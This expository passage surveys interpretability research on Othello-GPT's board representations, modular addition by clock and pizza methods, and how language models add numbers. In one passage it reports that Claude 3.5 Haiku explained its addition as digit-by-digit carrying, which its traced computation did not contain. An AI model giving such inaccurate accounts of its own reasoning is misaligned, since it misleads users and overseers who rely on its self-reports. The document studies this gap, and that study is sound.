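Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of implementation. They argue that even a contrived map gives us control, because we can use it to find which operation on the network will have the effect the algorithm predicts. They think a good explanation should also help us predict what the network will do in new situations.

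They give several reasons for this requirement. We see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, and we want to know what it would do in other cases or after more training. Tasks are also open-ended. A child who can compare shapes and faces by the two-comparison algorithm should be able to apply it to arrows. If not, we would doubt that the child had a general concept of sameness.

As evidence that algorithms can help with prediction, Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025). One task was to judge whether a price lies between two others, and a new version might give the prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. According to Geiger and colleagues, locating an algorithm's variables helped to predict how well a model would do on such variants, including cases that could defeat other methods. Roughly, the model was right when it had fitted the new input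 into the algorithm it already used. The result supports the link between algorithms and prediction, but the study used only linear maps, so it doesn't show that non-linear maps would predict worse.

The low IIA for new names in the Pythia experiments also supports the requirement. But success on new inputs is not enough. Complex maps scored over 80% on random equality networks, even though the objects were lists of random numbers, so the test swaps contained objects the map had never seen. Since the networks had learned nothing, the map must have learned something about sameness that it could apply to new objects.

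A prediction about swaps therefore tests the network and the map together. Predicting what the network does without the map is more informative. If a random network used the two-comparison algorithm, it would give correct answers in ordinary runs, but it doesn't. If Llama used the carry that the linear map found, removing that carry should cause errors in sums that need one, such as 27 + 64, but not in sums that don't, such as 18 + 11, unless another part of the model takes over.

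This standard makes the permissive definition less informative, because saying that a network implements carrying then tells us little more than that it adds. The question of how it adds becomes which algorithm best predicts its mistakes, its behaviour on unfamiliar sums and the effects of damaging it.

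## Othello-GPT and whether a network represents the board

Even if we knew which algorithm a network follows, we could still ask whether its internal states stand for anything. Philosophers and computer scientists often discuss this question using Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The lists never describe the board, but researchers can work out the exact board position after each move and check whether the network's activity matches it.

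In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if C3 is white, C4 is black and C5 is empty, White can play C5, which turns C4 white. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but the list of moves records only where each disc was placed.

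In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and it was given no information about which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and that copy's error rate was 0.02%.

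### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each option and picks the highest, got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. A probe with its own hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board, but not linearly.

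The non-linear probe might have computed the board itself, a common worry about powerful probes that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises. The same kind of probe got about 25% of squares wrong on the untrained network, so it could not work out the board from just any record of the moves. But it could still have done the last step of the computation.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly. They trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours". These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, better than non-linear probes that classified discs as black or white.

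| Player to move | Disc is | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

To get a disc's colour from "mine" or "yours", a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is. This is the same pattern as XOR, which a small hidden layer can compute but a single weighted sum cannot. This explains why the linear probes for colour scored only 75% in the 2023 experiments. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76%.

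Nanda and colleagues warned against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so one set of rules about "mine" and "yours" is enough, even though black and white seem the obvious categories to someone looking at a board. An analyst who tried only black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network had no linear code for the board. Other evidence also supports "mine" and "yours", so the choice of categories isn't arbitrary. Some attention heads, for example, attend only to every other move, which usually means the moves of one player.

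### Editing the board

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations partway through the network until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's top predictions and counted the moves that were missing or wrongly included.

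In 1,000 test cases the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Another 1,000 cases used boards that could never arise in legal play, so the network can't have memorised the answers for them. In those cases the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc worked even better, averaging 0.02 errors. These edits are good evidence that the network's predictions depend on the board information the probes decode, but they don't show how the network computes the board state.

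### Local rules

Othello-GPT can't keep track of the board by updating it after every move, as a human player does, because information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones. If a board is complete in layer 5 at one move, only later layers can use it at the next. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network has to work out most of the board again from the list of moves each time.

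Researchers who traced these calculations in 2024 found many rules that apply to small parts of the board. One neuron responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because a player who has just placed a disc at one end of a line has often captured discs along it. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a way to find such neurons automatically.

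These findings count against a single general procedure for flipping discs, but not against an internal board. Many local rules could together determine the state of each square, and other rules could use those states to choose moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* itself describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict moves.

The network doesn't always seem to need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, they could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves or close to it, so simpler clues may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the network probably uses both simple clues and the board.

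### Has the network learned the game?

The training data make a large difference. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested both versions by making them continue after unexpected but legal moves. The version trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship version failed immediately. Expert games cover a narrow range of positions, so a network can predict them well without learning rules that work outside that range.

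In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar features of the board. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model, an internal model of whatever produces the data. The similarity makes it less likely that these features are an accident of one network, but it doesn't show that the networks use them in the same way.

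Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained networks on a small number of examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, no better than the 0.71 of an untrained one. It was worse than the untrained one at distinguishing different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84, and it tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

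When Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to predict the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real one. They concluded that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out what is legal. This is weaker evidence about the original Othello-GPT, because their networks predicted a legal move only about 90% of the time. A network could also use a board in one task but not rely on that board after being retrained for another.

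High probe scores can also mislead, because much of the board is easy to guess. For instance, a recently placed disc probably still belongs to the player who placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with predictions from summaries of the moves that ignore captures. Only accuracy above this baseline suggests that the network tracks captures. The paper finds the strongest support for a world model when the probes label discs as "mine" and "yours".

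*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a weak causal link between board and moves in networks trained on games. The changes to the activations that most affected the board probe were almost unrelated to those that most affected the predicted move. The apparent conflict with the editing experiments may be due to where the probe was applied. It read the activations that feed directly into the output, where no layers remain to compute which moves are legal, so changing the board there may come too late. In Othello-GPT, the successful edits began in earlier layers.

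### Three criteria and one square

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation: information, use and possible misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues later applied them to a small circuit.

We can apply these criteria to the direction in Othello-GPT that supposedly represents C4 as "yours". The direction meets the information criterion if the probe for C4 is more accurate than a guess based on the moves alone. Across all squares, linear probes in the sixth of the eight layers are right about 99.4% of the time, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026).

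Suppose C3 is "mine", C4 is "yours", and C5 is empty and legal only because of this line. We can test whether the network uses its representation of the board by changing C4 to "mine" in that representation. If the network uses it, C5 should disappear from its predictions. The published experiments averaged over many squares, but their low error rates make this result likely.

The network can misrepresent C4 only if the direction can be active when C4 doesn't hold an opponent's disc. Editing the activations can easily cause this, but an error in normal play is better evidence because the network's own processes would have caused it.

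Philosophers disagree about whether the last criterion, misrepresentation, is necessary. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. He also objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes. But leaving it out of a test doesn't mean that representations can't be wrong, and we still need to know what would count as an error.

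*Use and usability* (2026) describes two ways to define errors, either by what the system's task requires or by the format in which its other parts can use the information. If we assume that only linearly readable information is usable, the mistakes of the best linear probe count as misrepresentations. This approach can mislead us about Othello-GPT. If the probe's categories are black and white, we would conclude that the network misrepresents about a quarter of the squares, but almost all of these errors disappear if the categories are "mine" and "yours".

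### An illegal move

The neuron that responds to A4 can cause an error in a realistic position. Suppose B4 and D4 are black and C4 is white. Black plays A4, which is legal because it traps a white disc on a diagonal. No disc between A4 and D4 changes colour, because B4 is already black. C4 is still white and White moves next, so C4 is "mine". But the neuron pushes C4 towards "yours", because it responds only to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not to their colours.

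Other parts of the network usually correct such mistakes, but suppose that this time they don't. C3 is white, C5 is empty, and no line makes C5 a legal move. The network still predicts C5, which would be legal if C4 were black.

It's natural to say that the network misrepresents C4. The later layers respond to C4 as they would to any opponent's disc, and C5 would be a legal move on the board the probes read. We can test this explanation by changing C4 back to "mine". If C5 then disappears from the predictions, the false reading of C4 caused that prediction.

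One could also describe the network as correctly following a different algorithm, since the neuron's conditions were met and it responded as usual. The network could still have misrepresented the board. Similarly, a person who judges distance by how blurred things look may apply this rule perfectly and still misjudge the distance on a foggy day. Whether the network has made an error about C4 depends on what the direction for C4 stands for, not on whether the neuron worked normally.

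Other illegal moves may involve no error about the board. If the probes read every square correctly and the network still predicts C5, a later rule may have promoted C5 for another reason, such as that it is often legal at that stage of the game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* found that the board read by its probes was closer to the true board than the networks' illegal predictions were. In those cases, the networks seem to have had the right information but did not use it.

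Passes are a promising place to look for real misrepresentation. A player with no legal move misses a turn, but the list of moves doesn't record this. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal in 0.06% of all positions, but in 1.3% of positions after a pass. One possible reason is that attention heads that attend to every second move assign moves to the wrong player after a pass. If so, the network should represent some discs as "yours" when they are "mine", and changing those representations back to "mine" should correct the prediction.

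Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 games from the network's predictions and found at least one illegal move in 115 of them. In a separate experiment, they replaced legal moves with illegal ones and trained a probe on the activations that followed. The probe distinguished legal from illegal moves 89% of the time. So the network's activity carries information about whether a move broke the rules, but Cao and colleagues haven't tested whether the network uses that information.

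### Four theories of content

To say that the direction for C4 can be wrong, we need a theory of what gives it its content. Informational theories, such as Fred Dretske's, start from reliable connections between a state and what it indicates, as smoke indicates fire. Training clearly strengthens such a connection between the network's activity and the board. But carrying information, without further restrictions, is too weak a requirement. Sutter and colleagues proved that an untrained transformer almost certainly produces different activations for different lists of moves, so its activations already determine the board.

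Information also can't be false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes this point by distinguishing what we can learn from a state's causal history from what the state is meant to represent. Suppose the direction for C4 is active for opponents' discs and for the occasional disc that a local rule gets wrong. Strictly, it then indicates "an opponent's disc or one of those exceptions". To count the exceptions as errors, an informational theory needs a further condition, such as what the state indicated while the network was learning.

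Teleosemantic theories, such as Millikan's and Neander's, meet that condition by appealing to functions acquired through selection, which training might give to parts of a network. If the direction for C4 helped the network by tracking the opponent's discs, then tracking them is its function, and the false reading after A4 is an error.

It is harder to say exactly what training selected. The network may need to represent only whether C4 can help make a move legal, which would fit the finding that retrained networks recover "enough of" the board. But *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a "myopic" network, which was trained without adjusting its activity at each move to help predict later moves. Probes could read much less of the board from it, which suggests that training normally also favours information that is useful beyond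 the next move. However, the myopic network was also worse at the game, which may partly explain why probes could read less from it.

Structural theories require relations among a system's internal states to match relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a creature that calls out legal moves and has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board. When Li and colleagues plotted Othello-GPT's probe weights for each square, they also found a faint grid, in which neighbouring squares tended to lie near one another. However, an untrained network also produced a jumbled version of the grid, and the plot isn't needed to explain the successful edits.

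A resemblance between the network and the board matters only if the network uses it. Iwan Williams argued in 2025 that structural matches can give language models content about the world if they help explain the models' success, but that a match alone is not enough. The neuron that responds to A4 is some evidence against the network using the board's layout, because it doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere, as a rule based on the layout might. The match between combinations of square states and legal moves is a better candidate, since the edits show that it is important.

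Structure also can't determine every detail of the content. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games by their starting board, their rule for legal moves and their rule for updating the board. If we swap the colours on Othello's starting board and let White go first, we get exactly the same lists of moves. So nothing in the training data could make a state represent black rather than white. The swap doesn't change which discs are "mine" and which are "yours", so these are better candidates for content.

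Even then, the lists alone don't connect the network to squares on a physical board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this connection with "bridge principles", such as the convention that each token names a particular square, and concludes that the network has learned an internal model of the board. This seems reasonable if "the board" means a position in an abstract game. A claim about physical discs would need more support, because most of the games were never played with them.

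According to conceptual-role theories, a state gets its content from how it interacts with other states. A state means "C4 is yours" if the right moves lead to it and if, together with "C3 is mine" and "C5 is empty", it leads to "C5 is legal". Training produces many of these connections, and they hold even for impossible boards. Geiger and colleagues also argue that what a structure represents depends partly on which algorithm the system implements, and they warn that looser standards for implementation may allow too many claims about representation.

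A human player's concept of an opponent's disc has further connections, for example to counting discs and winning. Othello-GPT learned only to predict moves, and most of its training games were played without strategy. We could say it has a thinner concept than a player does, or a different one. The theory doesn't specify how many connections a state can lack before its content changes.

### Ramsey's challenge

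William Ramsey had earlier argued, together with Stich and Garon, that networks might contain no separate beliefs. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asked the more general question of what a state must do to count as a representation and not just one cause among others. The firing pin of a gun responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but we don't need to say that it represents the trigger. Ramsey thought that many of the states called representations in neuroscience and in neural networks were like the firing pin. He was more willing to call internal models representations, because a system can use them in place of the thing they model.

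In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) replies that the states of brains and deep networks do meet Ramsey's demand. He argues that the world presents too many combinations of features to memorise, so any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the world's structure. Othello also has too many games to memorise, but it follows only that the network must exploit some regularities, and a large collection of local rules would do that too.

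The editing experiments are a better reply. Someone who treats the 64 square states as a board can predict nearly all the results from the rules of Othello, even for positions that can't occur in a game. With a purely causal description, they could list what each neuron does, but would need a separate calculation to predict the effect of each edit. What the states stand for therefore helps explain the results, since the predictions come from applying the rules to the board the states describe.

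The board we read from the network doesn't explain everything the network does. We can't use it to predict that C4 will read as "yours" after A4, because that error comes from a local rule that checks only whether two squares are occupied. To predict the illegal move to C5, we need both the rule that produces the error and the incorrect board that makes C5 look legal.

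## How networks add numbers, and whether they follow steps

Researchers have looked inside several networks that add, and most of the methods they found are not taught in school. The clearest results come from small networks trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and any total of 113 or more drops by 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network had four attention heads and 512 hidden nodes. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually added nearly all the others correctly.

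### Addition on a clock face

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2.

The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

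cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 9 are (0, −1) and those of 5 are (−0.87, 0.5). The identities turn these into (0.5, 0.87), the coordinates of 2.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between one number and the next. The correct answer gets the highest score, 1. On the clock, the correct answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87. With 113 numbers spaced evenly in order, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, so a tiny disturbance could make the network choose one of them.

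Using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, makes the correct answer stand out. Suppose a second dial places each hour 150 degrees after the previous one instead of 30. Here are the scores for 9 + 5 on both dials.

| Answer | 30-degree dial | 150-degree dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
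| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead of the correct answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The trained network used five circles, and its score for an answer c was approximately

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where each αₖ sets how much one circle counts. On the circle with k = 14, each number lies 14/113 of a turn after the last, or about 45 degrees.

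### Evidence that the network adds angles

If the network adds angles, its weights and activations should rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. Nanda and colleagues checked this with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the weights that encode the inputs, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The formula above accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

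Most of the hidden nodes can be grouped by circle. For 433 of the 512 nodes, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. The 44 nodes with frequency 14, for example, affected the scores only through waves of that frequency. Weighted sums of the nodes' activations closely matched the cosine and sine of a + b on each circle. So in this network we can say what a group of nodes contributes, even though no single node holds the sum.

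Experiments that altered the network's calculations support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's loss (the penalty that training reduces) much larger, while removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Replacing the activations of the 433 nodes with the values from their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

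These experiments show that the hidden layer contains the sum of the angles and that the network uses it. They show less clearly how the network obtains it. The identities require multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, but a node only applies a simple function to a weighted sum. Nanda and colleagues attributed the products to the attention heads and the hidden nodes together.

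### From memorising to adding

The network got all its training examples right early on but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 rounds of training, when it suddenly improved. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to see what was happening before the network improved.

They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. During the first 1,400 rounds, the network memorised the examples without using the five frequencies. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, its answers to the same examples depended increasingly on those frequencies, although its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. From then until about round 14,000, it lost what it had memorised and began to answer new pairs correctly.

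*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which interferes with the general method. Nanda and colleagues trained the network with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar restriction, their networks did not grok.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this case to show that interpretability can reveal how a network learns an algorithm as well as which algorithm it learns. The case also shows that a network need not have exactly one algorithm. For thousands of training rounds, this network contained both a memorised table and a partly formed general method, and its accuracy barely reflected the shift from one to the other.

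*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that learned modular addition with images in place of number tokens. It also generalised late and encoded the images as periodic features.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to a network can lead it to use a different method of addition. They called adding angles the clock method and the alternative the pizza method. Their networks added numbers modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. In the other, the attention heads gave every token the same fixed weight, so they could not help with multiplication.

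The pizza method averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25). It lies inside the circle at an angle of 210 degrees, half the sum of the two numbers' angles (420 degrees). For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the halfway point is at 30 degrees, in the opposite direction. All pairs that add to 2 have their halfway points on the line through these two points, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to find which line the point is closest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

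Absolute values make this easy. If the halfway point is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is the same for the opposite point, (−x, −y), and is roughly proportional to the cosine of the doubled angle. A network can compute an absolute value with two ordinary nodes, without multiplying its inputs, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The method has a weakness. The numbers 9 and 3 are opposite each other on the clock, so their halfway point is the centre, and so is the halfway point of 10 and 4. The first pair adds up to 12 and the second to 2, but nothing about the centre distinguishes them. More generally, the halfway point moves closer to the centre as the two numbers move apart on the circle, which weakens the score:

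clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. When they restricted the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. With one circle, the network got only 33% of sums right and failed at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91% right, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers.

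Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention heads could respond to their input. Networks with weak attention mostly used the pizza method and those with strong attention mostly used the clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Some networks may use different methods on different circles.

But most of the networks did not meet the researchers' strict test for arranging numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers did, and no more than 12% of those with two, three or four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' methods for later study. The comparison between clocks and pizzas therefore covers a minority of the networks that solved the task.

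### Attempts to unify the accounts

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Several whole numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

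The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each node is active when the answer lies in a certain stretch of one circle. That leaves many candidates, and the other circles rule most of them out. They proved that, if nodes follow simple waves, the number of circles needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention all followed this pattern.

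McCracken and colleagues also found that nodes in the first hidden layer respond to a sum of two waves, one for each number, and not to a product. Nanda and colleagues described the nodes with products, but the two descriptions may both be correct for different points in the calculation. McCracken and colleagues fitted the nodes' totals before the non-linear function, while Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations after it. Applying a non-linear function to a sum can create products. For example, squaring x + y gives x² + 2xy + y².

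Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), including many of the same researchers, published *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the first-layer nodes by frequency, and plotted their joint activity before the non-linear function. Both networks produced the filled disc expected of a pizza, whereas the clock method predicts points on the rim. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

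This is strong evidence that the two networks begin in the same way. But a shared first step does not by itself explain why the clock networks' scores depended so much less on the distance between the numbers. The later layers could still process the same disc differently.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about how networks combine shuffles of a deck of cards. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle, and small networks can learn to identify it. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks turn each shuffle into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same model and task in 2024 and concluded that networks sort shuffles into classes, such as all those that put a particular card first.

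Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that neither account included. With four cards, a network's weights can contain four vectors forming the corners of a tetrahedron. Each shuffle corresponds to a matrix that rearranges the corners, and where a given corner ends up determines the shuffle's class. So the matrices and the classes can be two aspects of one mechanism.

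Wu and colleagues tested their account by trying to use it to prove how accurate a network is. Someone who understands the network should be able to do this faster than by trying every input. For shuffles of five cards, proofs based on their account were three times faster than checking every input, and they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, the explanation or the method of proof may be missing something.

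### Different algorithms or different descriptions?

Two algorithms can look different only because researchers have described one of them badly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime use only a few frequencies. They had seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition, because researchers had arranged the numbers in their usual order.

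The paper arranges the numbers as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their exponents, 2 and 4, to get 6. The sixth power of 3 is 1, which matches 2 × 4 = 8, or 1 modulo 7. With the numbers in this order, the network again uses only a few frequencies and its nodes fall into groups as they do for addition, but here it adds exponents on a clock in order to multiply. Researchers made a similar discovery about Othello-GPT when they relabelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

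The clock and pizza methods still differ after the numbers are rearranged. They should fail in different ways when a network has only one circle, and Zhong and colleagues observed this difference. That is a good reason to call them different algorithms, whichever networks turn out to use them.

They can still be versions of a more general algorithm that arranges the numbers on circles, combines the two positions and adds up the scores. Similarly, a cash register that carries in decimal and one that carries in binary use the same general method, although their intermediate digits differ. McCracken and colleagues make the same point about a well-known search procedure, which programmers can write with different data structures. Marr's middle level can include both the general method and the detailed one. Researchers can use the general description to explain why networks need so few circles,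 but they need the detailed one to predict which sums fail after damage.

### Two paths to 95

Language models learn ordinary addition from text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36 + 59 =". They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of features, graphed which features influenced which others, and tested parts of the graph by changing features in the original model.

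The graph showed two main paths. One combined "about 36" with "about 60" to estimate a total of about 92. The other used only the last digits, going from "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to "the total ends in 5". Near the output, the two results together gave 95.

This works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to choose the right one. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten is not accurate enough, because it gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally close to 95 and 105.

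When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph contained no such steps. Presumably, the model learned this explanation from text about arithmetic and separately learned to add by being trained to predict the right answer. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

If the graph is right, the model has no carry to intervene on, but its estimate could easily be mistaken for one. Changing the estimate from about 92 to about 82 should change the answer to 85, as if the model had forgotten to carry. But changing it to about 72 should change the answer to 75, which forgetting to carry could not do. The supposed carry that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B failed a similar test.

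Carrying and estimating would also produce different mistakes. The sum 31 + 52 has no carry to omit, but a model that estimated it as 89 instead of 83 would answer 93, the number nearest to 89 that ends in 3. If a model often missed such sums by exactly 10, it would more likely be estimating than carrying.

The Anthropic study is limited mainly by its method, because the graph describes an imperfect substitute for the model. The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

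### Heuristics and helices

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had found a less orderly process in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They searched several language models, including Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, for the parts that matter most for short arithmetic problems. About 1.5% of the nodes in each layer were enough to account for most of the models' performance on these problems. Many of these nodes followed simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. One node, for example, was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, so it helped with 226 − 68 = 158. Others responded to a number's remainder after division or to a pattern in its digits.

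Each heuristic raises the scores of many answers, and the right answer scores highest because the most heuristics, or the strongest ones, raise its score. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off the nodes whose heuristics applied to a given problem, which lowered accuracy much more than switching off other nodes. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

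In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. One coordinate increases steadily with the number, while the others go round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For instance, 36 and 86 have the same position on the circle that repeats every 10. They proposed that the models combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, using a version of the clock method. When they replaced activations with values from their helix formula, the models mostly gave the same answers. However, they did not determine exactly how the models combine the helices.

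Two of the three models are the same in both studies, but the two accounts of how they add may be compatible. A wave with a period of 10 can peak at 5, 15, 25 and so on, and a node that is active only near those peaks looks like a heuristic for numbers that end in 5. A node that follows a slower wave looks like a heuristic for a range of numbers. The two paths in Claude are also consistent with this, because a circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit and the steadily increasing coordinate gives the approximate size.

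Researchers who inspect single nodes may therefore find a list of heuristics, while those who inspect the whole activation space of the same network find a helix. Under the stronger trigonometric account, the heuristics come from a few shared waves. Researchers could test this by changing the position on one circle and checking whether all the relevant heuristics change together. If the heuristics were independent, many should stay the same.

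All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the problems were short enough for a model to answer immediately, without writing out the steps. Newer models may use other methods, particularly when they write out their steps.

### Does a bag of heuristics count as an algorithm?

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific steps. A content-specific step is reliable only because of the particular contents it connects. For example, moving directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" usually leads to a truth, but only because most dogs bark, so the step gives no guidance about parrots. A non-content-specific step works in the same way whatever the contents. "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" together imply "Abe flies", and the same pattern works for robins.

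Shea argues that deep networks tend to learn content-specific steps. A network that labels images has to learn which pictures show trains, and learning this barely helps it identify pictures of cherries. He applies the distinction between content-specific and non-content-specific steps to patterns of activity across a layer, and counts the uniform arithmetic inside each node as a lower level. But he allows that networks can learn non-content-specific steps, and he treats the kind of step a given network has learned as an empirical question.

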